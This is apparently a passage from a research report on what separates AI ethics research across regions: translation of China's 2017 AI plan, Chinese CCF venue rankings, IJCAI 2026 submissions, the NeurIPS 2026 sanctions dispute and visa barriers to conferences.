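### How an innovation centre became dominance

When a Chinese document does attract foreign attention, most readers depend on someone else's English translation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give the example of a disputed phrase in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released on 20 July 2017. The phrase describes what China should become by 2030.

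English readers soon had several versions. The government published its own summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), on the day of release. News reports followed, including AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* and *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. On 1 August, four China specialists published the whole text in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

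| Version | China's aim for 2030 |
|---|---|
| *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* | "a global innovation center" |
| AP | "leading world center for artificial intelligence innovation" |
| Wang, for CGTN | "the world's premier AI innovation center" |
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center of the world", a reading they take from a Chinese commentator and participants in a workshop they held in 2019. They say the use of "the" in DigiChina's translation encouraged Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, to tell an American audience later in 2017 that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and that the Chinese government had said so.

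The Chinese wording doesn't show which version is right, because Chinese has no articles and the adjective in the phrase, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major". Japanese has no articles either, so the translation by the Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017), could leave the question open, whereas an English translator has to choose.

It is also hard to blame DigiChina alone. Chinese state television had used an even stronger phrase eleven days earlier. In the same passage of the plan, the State Council set the goals of reaching "world-leading levels" and "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The plan opened by describing AI as a new focus of international competition. A reader of the full translation would reasonably conclude that China wanted to be ahead. The translators' own commentary was titled *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (DigiChina,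 2017).

Retellings changed the plan's meaning more than translation did. Being a main centre of innovation, or even the main one, is different from dominating an industry. Washington Examiner's *Google* went further than Schmidt and described dominance as a plan of the Chinese military. European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions*, from a business association in China, said the plan's target was to be "the dominant global player". A complete translation was free online, with the translators' names and an address for corrections, but it could not help people who relied on a summary.

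An accurate translation of an ethical term can still hide a disagreement. Chinese official documents call for AI to be *yi ren wei ben*, usually translated as "people-centered", which sounds much like the European Union's "human-centric". Di Toro points out that the European guidelines give human beings a unique moral primacy, while the Chinese foreign ministry's 2022 position paper does not. Readers need to know the surrounding debate to notice the difference.

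### What human translators choose

Human translation takes so much skilled labour per document that translators must be selective. DigiChina's four translators knew both the language and Chinese technology policy, and an outside colleague commented on their draft. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hired a company to translate the *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, and CSET's own translation lead edited the result.

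Translators of Chinese writing on AI have mostly selected government documents, including a plan for universities and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy. CSET's translation of the "AI Plus" policy prints important Chinese terms beside the English so that readers can check them. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI covers a wider range of writing, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, reports in English on Chinese work on AI safety. But translators give a new State Council policy priority over a philosopher's article on consent. Foreign readers can therefore learn what Chinese officials want but very little of what Chinese ethicists argue, including where they differ from the officials.

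Translation into Chinese depends less on such projects. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, translated the charter of the American company OpenAI, among other documents. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that Tencent's research institute has published many articles explaining foreign, especially European, ethics principles to Chinese readers. Chinese scholars who read English do the same in their own papers.

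No study seems to have tested whether translating an AI ethics article brings it more foreign citations. Scholars have cited the DigiChina translation, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues did so as an example of a misleading rendering. The closest evidence on research papers is old and comes from chemistry. *The Emergence of China as a Leading Nation in Science* (2009) reports that Chinese-language journals cited international work but were rarely cited in return, while international journals did cite the *Chinese Journal of Chemistry*, which is published in English. That suggests English helps, but journals differ in more than language, and a chemist abroad may need less context to use a result than an ethicist needs to follow an argument.

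ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend publishing important papers in two languages, which would mean translators no longer choose which ones foreign readers can read. But the extra work tends to fall on non-native English speakers, who already do the most work to overcome language barriers. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, they put more effort than native speakers into spreading their research in several languages. Translating only the title and abstract takes less work and at least lets foreign searchers find the article. American and British authors could do this too, in Chinese or Spanish.

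### Machine translation and the question of what to read

Few of the scientists surveyed in 2021 used machine translation, but that was before ChatGPT. An ethicist in Boston can now get a readable English version of a Chinese article from a language model within minutes, for almost nothing. Models will still make mistakes with terms like *zhuyao*, and results tend to be worse in languages with little text online, including many African ones. But not knowing Chinese, Japanese or Spanish is no longer a good excuse for leaving a relevant article unread.

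The ethicist must still know that the article exists. Researchers find most of what they read through reference lists, colleagues, reviewers and searches, and for an English speaker these all lead mainly to more work in English. A search also requires the right terms. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for both "AI ethics" and "AI morality" in Chinese, because Chinese writers sometimes use the two interchangeably.

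Language models could do this searching too, but they did badly in an early test. *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert* (2023) asked several chatbots questions in English about a subject with far more scholarship in Balkan languages than in English. Although the chatbots could handle many languages, 92% of the references they produced were in English, 8% were in German, and none were in a Balkan language. The researchers blamed search rankings that favour English and thought a person relying uncritically on Google Scholar would have done about as badly.

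The test covered only about 40 references and used models that are long out of date. Current systems can search in Chinese and summarise the results, provided they have access to the database and the user thinks to ask. Di Toro's 151 articles come to about six a week, and anyone could skim that many translated abstracts in one short sitting. It is harder to tell which of the six are worth reading in full, since the usual clues, such as the journal's or author's standing, mean little to an outsider.

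Better translation would not remove the separation that Zhao and colleagues measured at NeurIPS, where everyone already publishes in English. Good machine translation makes it easy to read a paper from another research community once someone has pointed it out, but there is little evidence so far that it leads people to look for such papers themselves.

### Using a model to write in English

Language models may help authors more than readers. Correcting a draft used to require a colleague's help or a paid editor, and respondents from the poorer countries with low English proficiency mostly had neither. Amano and colleagues therefore urged journals and universities to allow appropriate use of AI for English proofreading.

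FAccT's rules for 2026 allowed part of this. Every submission needed a statement on the use of generative AI. The ACM, the computing society that publishes the proceedings, barred authors from using language models to write text, but allowed them, with attribution, to use the models to edit grammar and style, to summarise, and to structure figures or tables. This policy was in force at the January deadline, and the programme chairs said academic norms on the subject were shifting quickly.

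These rules allow an author in Osaka to write a paper in rough English and have a model correct it. It is less clear whether they allow the author to write it in Japanese and have a model translate it, since the model would then produce every English sentence, even though the author supplied every idea. The chairs do not list translation among the permitted uses. The safe course is to draft in English first, which is the slow part of writing the paper.

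Enforcement also caused trouble, because some reviewers and area chairs suspected that authors had used models without disclosing it, and policed the rule when they should have been assessing the paper. The chairs called this "a difficult and unpleasant role" and asked their successors for a systematic policy. They published no figures on how many papers came under suspicion or where the authors worked, so we cannot tell whether non-native speakers suffered more. But non-native speakers have the most reason to use such help, so they are the most likely to have something to declare.

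Another change at FAccT that year may have helped them more. For the first time, the conference let authors revise promising papers for about three and a half weeks and resubmit them, and 216 of the 325 accepted papers came through this route. The chairs introduced it for papers that needed further development or clarification, and a few weeks of rewriting can often clarify an argument obscured by poor English. Authors still had only three days to write a rebuttal of up to 5,000 characters, which is tight for anyone working in a second language.

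## Career credit and publication norms: why researchers choose different venues

Even researchers who write good English choose where to send a paper based on how much credit it will earn at home, how hard it is to get accepted, and who will read it. For many computer scientists in China, a paper at FAccT reaches the right readers but earns them little or no credit.

Suppose a department awards ten points for a paper at a class A conference, five for class B, and none for a conference that is not on its list. A student whose paper has a 15% chance at a class A conference can expect an average of 1.5 points from submitting it there. FAccT accepts about a third of its submissions, but if it is not on the list, the student would earn no points even if the paper were accepted. The point values are invented, but the example shows why an easier or more suitable venue may not attract the paper.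 A professor with a permanent post may no longer need the points, so these incentives should matter most to students and junior staff.

### How Chinese universities use the CCF list

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computing, sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. These classes are officially recommendations, and each university decides how to use them. The Chinese technology site Leiphone says in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, its report on a conference discussed below, that universities tie the classes directly to promotion and performance reviews. The journal IRRJ (2026) noted in a social media post that Chinese universities often do not "count" publications in venues that are not on the list.

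Several Chinese universities rank publication venues themselves or use the CCF's rankings. Peking University recommends to its AI researchers every class A and B venue in the latest CCF edition, plus a short supplement that includes psychology and neuroscience journals. Tsinghua's computer scientists drew up their own two-class list, *清华大学计算机学科群推荐学术会议和期刊列表（TH-CPL）* (2019). The list defines what students should publish for their degrees and encourages them to try class A venues first. South China University of Technology scores conferences numerically, giving 0.8 to AAAI and CVPR, for example, and 0.7 to some others. China University of Petroleum (2025) posts a calendar of submission deadlines grouped by CCF class.

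The form of a paper matters as well as the venue. CCF's 2019 edition covered only full papers, not short papers, demonstrations or workshops, as the website XCC (2019) reported. Sun Yat-sen University applies a similar rule to competitions. Under its 2026 rules, graduate students can earn points in contests run by class A or B conferences, but not in contests at workshops.

According to these documents, a doctoral student can look up the value of most computing conferences in advance but will have difficulty finding one for FAccT. The documents don't show how much a hiring committee relies on the classes when it can read a candidate's papers.

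### Where the ethics venues stand

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a separate society from CCF, publishes its own list. The table compares the 2024 edition of that list with *CCF评级AI方向整理*, an undated copy of CCF's sections on AI and on human-computer interaction. IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) is already in class B in that copy.

| Venue | CCF, AI and human-computer interaction | Chinese Association for AI, 2024 |
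|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, AAAI | A | A |
| CHI (human-computer interaction) | A | A |
| IJCAI | B | A |
| AIES | Absent | C |
| FAccT | Absent | Absent |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (journal) | Absent | B |
| *AI & Society*, *Minds and Machines* (journals) | Absent | C |

The copy omits CCF's other sections, including the one for interdisciplinary subjects, so FAccT or AIES could be listed there. But a computer scientist with a paper on fairness would clearly do better to send it to NeurIPS, AAAI or CHI, if it has a chance of being accepted. So some Chinese work on AI ethics probably goes to general conferences, and a count of Chinese authors at FAccT won't include it.

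CCF also changes its list slowly. The last four editions date from 2015, 2019, 2022 and 2026. XCC reported that CCF aimed only for small adjustments in 2019, when the one AI conference it added was NLPCC, which it runs itself. Between editions, CCF has issued corrections such as CCF (2024), which updates conference names. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that began in 2013, was not among the seven class A conferences in AI in 2019. ICLR is now in class A and IJCAI is not, so the total is still seven. FAccT is newer and much smaller than ICLR.

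Law and philosophy faculties make little use of any of this. Their nearest equivalent is the CSSCI, an index of Chinese-language social science journals that universities commonly use to decide whether an article counts towards promotion. A philosopher in Wuhan can meet her department's requirements with articles that few people at FAccT will see. A paper in FAccT's proceedings may bring her little credit, since her colleagues think of a conference paper as a draft. Universities differ in how they credit foreign journals, and there seems to be no systematic comparison of their policies in law or philosophy.

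Chinese computer scientists get credit for publishing in some Chinese-language journals. At the request of CAST, the national association of scientific societies, the China Computer Federation (CCF, 2022) graded 67 computing journals and placed several Chinese-language ones in the top tier. The Chinese Association for AI recommends 19 domestic journals, all of them technical. A computer scientist who publishes an ethical argument in a Chinese philosophy journal gets no credit under that list, so the incentives also separate computer scientists from philosophers within China.

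Universities still want journal rankings after any particular list is discontinued. In March 2026, XJTLU Library's *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026) announced that the Chinese Academy of Sciences would no longer update its widely used ranking. A week before that notice, another group had published *2026新锐期刊分区表*, which ranks 22,299 journals from engineering to the arts, along with 15 sets of computing proceedings.

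### Other countries' rankings

Like China, Brazil ranks conferences. Its federal agency for graduate education has used the ranking, called Qualis, to assess university programmes. One conference directory lists *IJCAI 2026* with the top grade in both Qualis (A1) and ICORE, an international ranking, but a B in China's CCF ranking. If a Brazilian and a Chinese researcher write a paper together for IJCAI, it may therefore count as a top-conference publication only for the Brazilian.

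American departments have no national list to follow, but some keep their own. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* puts an asterisk beside the conferences that count in CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers. Britain has tried to avoid such lists. In its 2021 national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, expert panels graded the submitted work itself and were told to ignore journal rankings. That should make it safer for a British university to support a FAccT paper, although hiring committees may still consider where a candidate has published.

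The Chinese system differs mainly in how closely universities follow the judgement of one professional society, CCF. When CCF moves a conference to a different class, Peking University's recommendations change automatically, because they refer to the latest edition of CCF's list. In this case the effect at Peking was small, since it recommends class B venues too.

### What IJCAI 2026 can and cannot show

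Leiphone reported from IJCAI's closing session in Bremen that China had submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, even though CCF had lowered the conference from A to B. The downgrade looks like a natural experiment, because Chinese researchers should have sent fewer papers if they choose conferences for credit. Leiphone concluded that people probably overrate CCF's influence.

The dates don't support that conclusion. IJCAI's *Important Dates* gives 12 January 2026 as the deadline for abstracts and 19 January for full papers. *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition* (2026), the new list as reposted on a personal website, is dated March 2026. Most authors therefore probably submitted while IJCAI was still a class A conference. If so, their numbers don't show how they respond to a downgrade.

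The timing is not completely certain. Leiphone wrote in late August that the Chinese debate over the downgrade had gone on for more than half a year, so some authors may have heard in January that it was coming. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's undated page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* lists IJCAI under class B alongside its January deadlines, but someone could have moved it there later.

IJCAI's downgrade to CCF B seems to have affected papers already under review. A faculty page at Northeastern University in Shenyang lists *RegionCache* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), an IJCAI paper on image generation, as "CCF B". Universities may differ on whether they count a venue's class at submission or at publication.

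Even if the downgrade had come earlier, the total would be hard to interpret, because Leiphone gives no 2025 figure for Chinese submissions to compare with the 4,000. IJCAI also introduced a fee in 2026. NetEase's *IJCAI 2026前瞻* (2026) explains that a submission cost $100 if any of its authors appeared on another submission, so a professor named on ten papers would face a bill of $1,000. The organisers use the money to reward reviewers. According to Leiphone, the share of papers qualifying for the exemption rose from 25% in earlier years to 40%, so the fee probably changed how large laboratories submitted.

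IJCAI accepted 541 of the Chinese papers, or about 13.3%. Austria had the highest rate of any country, at 32.8%, and the rate for France, Italy and the Netherlands was 22.4%, though the programme chair, Diego Calvanese, warned that a few papers can change a small country's rate considerably. Before the conference, NetEase's *82 篇论文撑起的判断* (2026) estimated that IJCAI had accepted 990 of just over 5,400 submissions. The 990 fits the closing figures, but the 5,400 must be too low, because it would mean that countries other than China had a combined acceptance rate of about 34%, higher than Austria's. If China submitted 60% of the papers, the rate for all other countries was about 17%.

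The class A label may have lowered the Chinese rate by attracting many papers with little chance of acceptance, but weaker English, biased reviewers or a different mix of topics could produce the same gap.

IJCAI 2027, in Kyoto, will be a better test because researchers will know about the downgrade before they submit. If CCF classes matter, China's share of submissions should fall, while researchers in countries that still rank IJCAI at the top should keep submitting as before. Any fee that stays in place will affect both years. The move from Germany to Japan complicates the comparison, since many Chinese researchers could not get to Bremen. The organisers could provide earlier evidence by publishing the number of papers that authors withdrew between March and the decisions on 29 April 2026. Chinese authors who cared mainly about the class had reason to withdraw and submit to NeurIPS, which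 had a deadline in early May.

### Work in forms that outsiders miss

Researchers publish in different places partly because of career credit and partly because fields differ in what they regard as a normal publication. These different norms can keep people from finding work even when they are looking for it.

Machine learning researchers often post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before review is complete. Their colleagues may discuss it for months before the conference. A lawyer who waits for the journal literature will find the argument after its authors have moved on to other work. Computer scientists, meanwhile, may never open a law review, where one article can run to several times the 14 pages FAccT allows.

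Ethical reasoning also appears inside technical papers. In its author guide, ACM FAccT (2026) says authors should include a statement of the ethical concerns they considered, and lets them add a "positionality statement" on how their own background shaped the work. Other conferences use checklists. These sections may contain a careful argument about consent or misuse, but a search for ethics papers by title or keyword won't find it. For instance, after the NeurIPS decisions on the Duke videos, the authors stated in papers on image recognition that nobody should use the data.

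Other work never reaches a journal or a conference. Researchers at policy institutes write reports, and much of the English-language discussion of AI safety takes place in blog and forum posts. In China, essays on WeChat, such as those Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied, have a similar role. These formats are quick to publish and can reach officials or engineers who don't read journals. But they generally earn little academic credit, and citation databases cover them poorly. An ethicist who searches only journals will miss the forum posts and WeChat essays written in other countries.

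### What could change the incentives

Reformers have proposed or tried several ways to make publishing in foreign venues worth researchers' time. No before-and-after comparison seems to show that any of them increased engagement between regions.

FAccT already offers a non-archival option, under which it reviews and presents a paper but does not publish it in full. It introduced the option for people in law, policy, the social sciences and the humanities, who need to be free to publish the paper in a journal later. Authors choose at registration and cannot switch afterwards. Both kinds of paper have the same length limit and quality standard, and reviewers don't know which option the authors chose. A Chinese legal scholar could present an argument at FAccT in June and then publish it in a Chinese journal that counts towards her promotion. She would have to present it first, because FAccT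 generally refuses work that has already appeared elsewhere.

Non-archival papers can be harder for readers to access. In 2026 the proceedings carried only the title, authors and abstract of a non-archival paper, and under FAccT's publication instructions, authors could choose whether to link to the full text. Someone who missed the talk might have to wait for the journal article, which could be in Chinese. Non-archival papers also don't earn career credit for Chinese computer scientists, who need a full published paper in a listed venue.

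In a journal-to-conference track, the author publishes in a journal first, and a conference then invites the paper for presentation without a full new review. This would suit Chinese researchers whose universities follow the Chinese Association for AI's list, because it puts *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in class B. An author could get credit for the journal article and still reach FAccT's audience. Neither CCF nor the university would have to change its rules, but FAccT would have to make an exception to its policy on published work.

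Recognising the ethics conferences would be the most direct remedy. CCF could rank FAccT in the next edition of its list, but at the usual pace that edition would not appear until about 2029 or 2030. Departments could act sooner. Peking University already supplements the CCF list with journals its researchers need, and a department that wanted more work on AI ethics could add FAccT in the same way.

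The Chinese Association for AI's list also offers a possible test, because it includes AIES, in class C, but not FAccT. If recognition attracts authors, the number of Chinese papers should have grown faster at AIES than at FAccT since AIES joined the list. Researchers could check this by counting papers in the published proceedings. But class C is a weak incentive, and many universities follow CCF instead, so finding no difference would not prove that a higher class would also fail to attract authors.

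Joint special issues would not require changes to any list of journals that earn credit. Editors from two regions would choose a journal that earns credit in both, such as *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which the Chinese Association for AI puts in class A, and invite papers on one question. Because authors can appear in the same issue without reading one another, the editors would encourage more engagement by pairing each article with a reply from the other region. The replies would need to be full papers, because many Chinese universities may not count anything shorter.

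## Getting to the meeting: visas, sanctions and conference locations

Researchers use machine learning conferences both to publish papers and to meet each other, so a rule about who may submit can keep them from doing either. Those refused a visa can't attend in person. In March 2026, the NeurIPS handbook included a link that appeared to exclude several of China's largest technology companies. Chinese scientific bodies responded by discouraging all Chinese researchers from taking part.

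### The NeurIPS dispute

The NeurIPS Foundation, the American non-profit that runs the conference, released its 2026 handbook on 23 March. In a new passage, the foundation said that US law forbade it to provide "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it would therefore reject their papers. The passage linked to a US Treasury search tool. According to The Wire China, the tool's database includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the facial recognition companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

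On 25 March, CCF called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to oversee reviews. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two researchers at Tencent, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who declined senior roles. Researchers outside China refused too. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee any papers, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports.

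The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) condemned NeurIPS the same day, accusing the organisers of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). On 27 March it stopped funding travel to the conference and withdrew one form of credit for papers there.

NeurIPS apologised and changed the rule on 27 March as well. NeurIPS (2026) wrote that the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the law required NeurIPS to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It said the corrected policy matched its own past practice and that of the ACM and IEEE, a large engineering society.

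### Which sanctions list the rule covered

Press reports differ on which US list is involved. Yicai Global (2026) referred to the "entity list". Tang, writing for the same outlet, named the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which he said includes about 873 Chinese entities. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's website also named the SDN list and described Huawei, SenseTime and three other Chinese companies as being on it.

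The original passage did not name a list. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis that quotes it, explains that the Treasury tool searches both the SDN list and milder ones. One of the milder lists covers companies that the United States associates with the Chinese military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Entity List is a separate list that the Commerce Department uses to control exports.

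| List | Legal effect | First rule, 23 March | Corrected rule, 27 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals | Freezes assets and bars Americans from almost all dealings | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (non-SDN) | Bars Americans from trading the companies' securities | Apparently excluded | Accepted |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Restricts exports | Not in the linked tool | Not mentioned |

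The corrected rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It explicitly admits institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. The page also attributes the SDN list to the State Department, although the Treasury maintains it. In the April handbook, NeurIPS (2026) reduced the passage to a link and repeated the mistake by labelling it as State Department guidelines.

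The correction therefore readmitted companies such as Huawei, but not every Chinese institution. The Wire China says the remaining list is aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but if Tang's count is right, the list affects many other organisations too. Caixin's summary mentions no Chinese university on the list. Most Chinese academics were probably eligible under both versions, unless they had a co-author or second post at a listed company.

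For AI ethics, which companies are sanctioned matters more than how many. Several make the surveillance technology that ethicists criticise. In 2020, NeurIPS reviewers could make two research groups drop the Duke videos because both groups wanted to publish there. Reviewers would have had no such influence over authors who could not submit. Some critics may still want these companies kept out, because a NeurIPS paper brings prestige and helps with recruitment. But a sanctions list excludes a company's papers on privacy protection as well as those on tracking pedestrians.

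### The IEEE precedent and the unsettled law

The dispute resembled one in 2019, when IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals and conferences after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. CCF protested in much the same way. That dispute ended when the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not restrict peer review.

The Commerce Department's answer does not settle the 2026 case, because Treasury sanctions are a different body of law. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. IEEE could continue to review and copyedit work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. But that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, not people reviewing for an institution on the SDN list.

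*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also discusses a 2024 settlement in which the Treasury accepted that people under sanctions could speak at certain public conferences. It was narrow and excluded payments and technical assistance. Peer review involves more than speaking, since reviewers suggest changes and authors revise. According to the analysis, no court has decided whether this counts as a forbidden service. The foundation may therefore still be stricter than the law requires.

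In 2026 the foundation changed only its own policy, which it could change again, whereas in 2019 a government department settled the question. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should at least disclose whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption.

### What CAST withdrew

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) took narrower measures than some reports suggested. Its *Statement* (2026) applies only to NeurIPS 2026. CAST ended its own travel grants for the conference and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. Researchers could still attend NeurIPS with money from a university, a company or another grant.

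The loss of credit was also limited. Applicants for CAST-funded projects could no longer list a NeurIPS 2026 paper among their "representative achievements", the works they submit as their best. CAST did not mention degrees, hiring or promotion, which universities decide. NeurIPS seems to have remained in class A of the CCF list, so most departments could presumably still count its papers.

CAST added that it still recognised the academic influence of these papers if the relevant Chinese societies had fairly evaluated them. It did not explain how societies should evaluate the papers, or whether a favourable evaluation would let an author list a paper again. CCF, which had called for the boycott two days earlier, would be an obvious candidate to evaluate computing papers. CAST notes that only the Chinese text is authoritative, so the English version is a poor basis for finer distinctions.

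Researchers may have reacted more to the political signal than to the wording. A Chinese scientist who had been a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit for fear of appearing "politically incorrect" and harming their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors in other regions and companies faced different pressures; one nervous author can keep an international team from submitting.

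### After the apology

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. In the following weeks, national scientific bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote on social media that China needed a more equal system of academic evaluation and should not depend on rules set by others.

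However, not all Chinese researchers withdrew. The published list of organisers still includes Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group as a chair of the evaluations and datasets track. But the presence of a few senior people is weak evidence of what thousands of students decided in May.

The organisers do not appear to have published submission or acceptance figures by country. Attendance is also unknown because the Sydney meeting does not open until 6 December 2026. NeurIPS received many more workshop proposals than in the previous year and later reopened registration for leftover places in Sydney and Atlanta, but neither fact is evidence about Chinese participation.

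Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the 50 largest contributing institutions at ICLR's meeting in Rio de Janeiro that April, according to an analysis reported by the South China Morning Post. That figure doesn't show how the dispute affected submissions, because ICLR (2026) had finished reviewing by the end of March and researchers had submitted their papers long before the dispute.

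Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) recorded the institutions behind every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Once the affiliations for 2026 are public, anyone could repeat this and check whether the share from Chinese institutions fell at NeurIPS but not at similar conferences. If so, the boycott or CAST's measures would be the likely cause.

### Visas as a filter

Authors whom a conference welcomes may still be unable to attend. At IJCAI 2026 in Bremen, China had the most registrations of any country, 669, or 26% of the total. Germany, the host, had 667. But Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than had registered. Bo An, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said a large part of the reason was that some visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants.

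This is one organiser's account, and nobody has published the number of refusals or of people who came. The registration figure is also a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers planned to travel. Conferences commonly require a registered author for each paper, and SIGDIAL (2026), a smaller conference on dialogue systems, removes papers without one. China had 669 registrations for 541 accepted papers, or about 1.2 per paper. If IJCAI accepted about 990 papers in all, the rest of the world had about 4.2 registrations per paper. Many Germans probably came without a paper, which explains some of the difference. But many Chinese groups may have registered just one person to get their paper published.

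African researchers have had trouble getting visas for AI conferences for years. In 2018, dozens of people who had planned to attend the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal could not get Canadian visas in time, or at all. In 2019, Canada again refused visas to more than a dozen prospective attendees. ICLR chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 conference partly because of these visa problems, but the pandemic forced the event online. ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023.

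There is less evidence about South Asian researchers, but visa statistics for all travellers suggest that many face similar odds. In 2024, Schengen countries, which include Germany and France, refused roughly half of the short-stay visa applications made in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Nigeria, and about 15% of those made in India. Academics with an invitation may do better than the average applicant, and students with little money may do worse.

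Visa requirements also favour people who have travelled before. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) advises applicants for Australian visas to supply evidence of earlier foreign trips and attendance at similar events. For the United States, it suggests proof of funding and of ties to the applicant's home country. All this is easy to provide for a professor who attended the last three conferences, but much harder for a doctoral student in Dhaka going to her first, who probably has the fewest foreign contacts.

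The effort of applying for a visa can keep researchers away. Roudi has never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time an Iranian must spend applying for an American visa, and he told The Transmitter that no such conference was worth it. Attendance counts by country of employment would miss this problem because he works in London, and visa refusal statistics would miss it because he did not apply.

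### Pressure from governments and employers at home

Even researchers who can get visas may have a government or employer that discourages contact with foreign colleagues. In the United States, much of the caution dates from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. It ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, as The Wire China notes. American applicants for federal grants must still disclose foreign positions and funding, and a 2022 law required agencies to deny grants to members of certain foreign recruitment programmes.

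These rules don't forbid American ethicists from attending a workshop in Beijing or responding to a Chinese paper, but researchers may not know which contacts will attract an investigation. Mengye Ren of New York University said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said he was very careful with Chinese colleagues, even though all his research is in the public domain. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he told The Wire China.

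The same professor now finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. This could matter for decades, because if fewer Chinese students train in the United States, fewer will return with American colleagues who know their work. In chemistry, Qiu and colleagues found that American training roughly halved the citation discount for scientists in China.

Ethicists may be less affected than the computer scientists who were interviewed, since a paper on informed consent rarely involves technology that export rules cover. But a philosopher who wants to criticise surveillance with Chinese colleagues may have other reasons to worry about attention from either government.

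Evidence of Chinese limits on travel is thinner. Staff at Chinese public universities generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work. The news aggregator ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026) mentions that Beijing reportedly prevented the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving. But they were entrepreneurs involved in a takeover by Meta, so the case is weak evidence about academics. The best-documented Chinese measure is CAST's statement, which made one conference less attractive without banning travel to it.

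### Moving the conference and changing the calendar

Organisers control a conference's country, dates and deadline, though not who gets a visa. Rotating the location shares the burden more fairly over time. A meeting in Kigali is easier for many Africans to reach, and one in Sydney doesn't require a US visa. But every country refuses some visa applicants, and the experience in Bremen suggests that moving a conference out of the United States doesn't guarantee access for Chinese researchers.

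Moving the meeting doesn't change the law that applies to the organisers either. NeurIPS put its main site in Australia for 2026, but its American foundation still had to follow US sanctions, and the conference's visa page now also links to Australia's sanctions list. The Transmitter reports that some researchers want the foundation to leave US jurisdiction. That could free it from some American restrictions, but it would be subject to another country's laws, and its American committee members would probably still have to follow US law.

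Earlier decisions on papers help people who would get a visa if they had enough time. FAccT moved its final decisions up to 15 April 2026, which gave authors about two months before the June meeting in Montreal. The timetable also had to include a new round of revisions, so reviewers had little more than a week to judge revised papers. The FAccT chairs admitted that some reviews lacked enough detail to be useful and recommended a longer schedule. Opening submissions earlier would leave more time for both reviews and visa applications, but the papers would be older when presented.

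Newcomers often first present at workshops, where authors have even less time to get a visa. NeurIPS (2026) suggested 29 August as the deadline for workshop papers, just over three months before the conference. On its visa page, NeurIPS warns that authors who wait for acceptance before applying for a visa will very likely get a decision too late. It advises them to register and apply beforehand, and gives early applicants longer to cancel. That reduces the financial risk, but authors still have to pay first and spend weeks preparing documents for a paper that reviewers may reject.

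Holding a conference at several sites makes the timing more difficult, because authors need to know which country they will present in before they apply for a visa. NeurIPS authors had until 30 September to state their preferred location, and the organisers could assign them to Australia, the United States or France only after that. NeurIPS advised people to apply for Australian visas six to eight weeks before travelling, so someone hoping to arrive on 6 December should have applied between 11 and 25 October. Assigning sites used up much of the time between acceptance and when they needed to apply.

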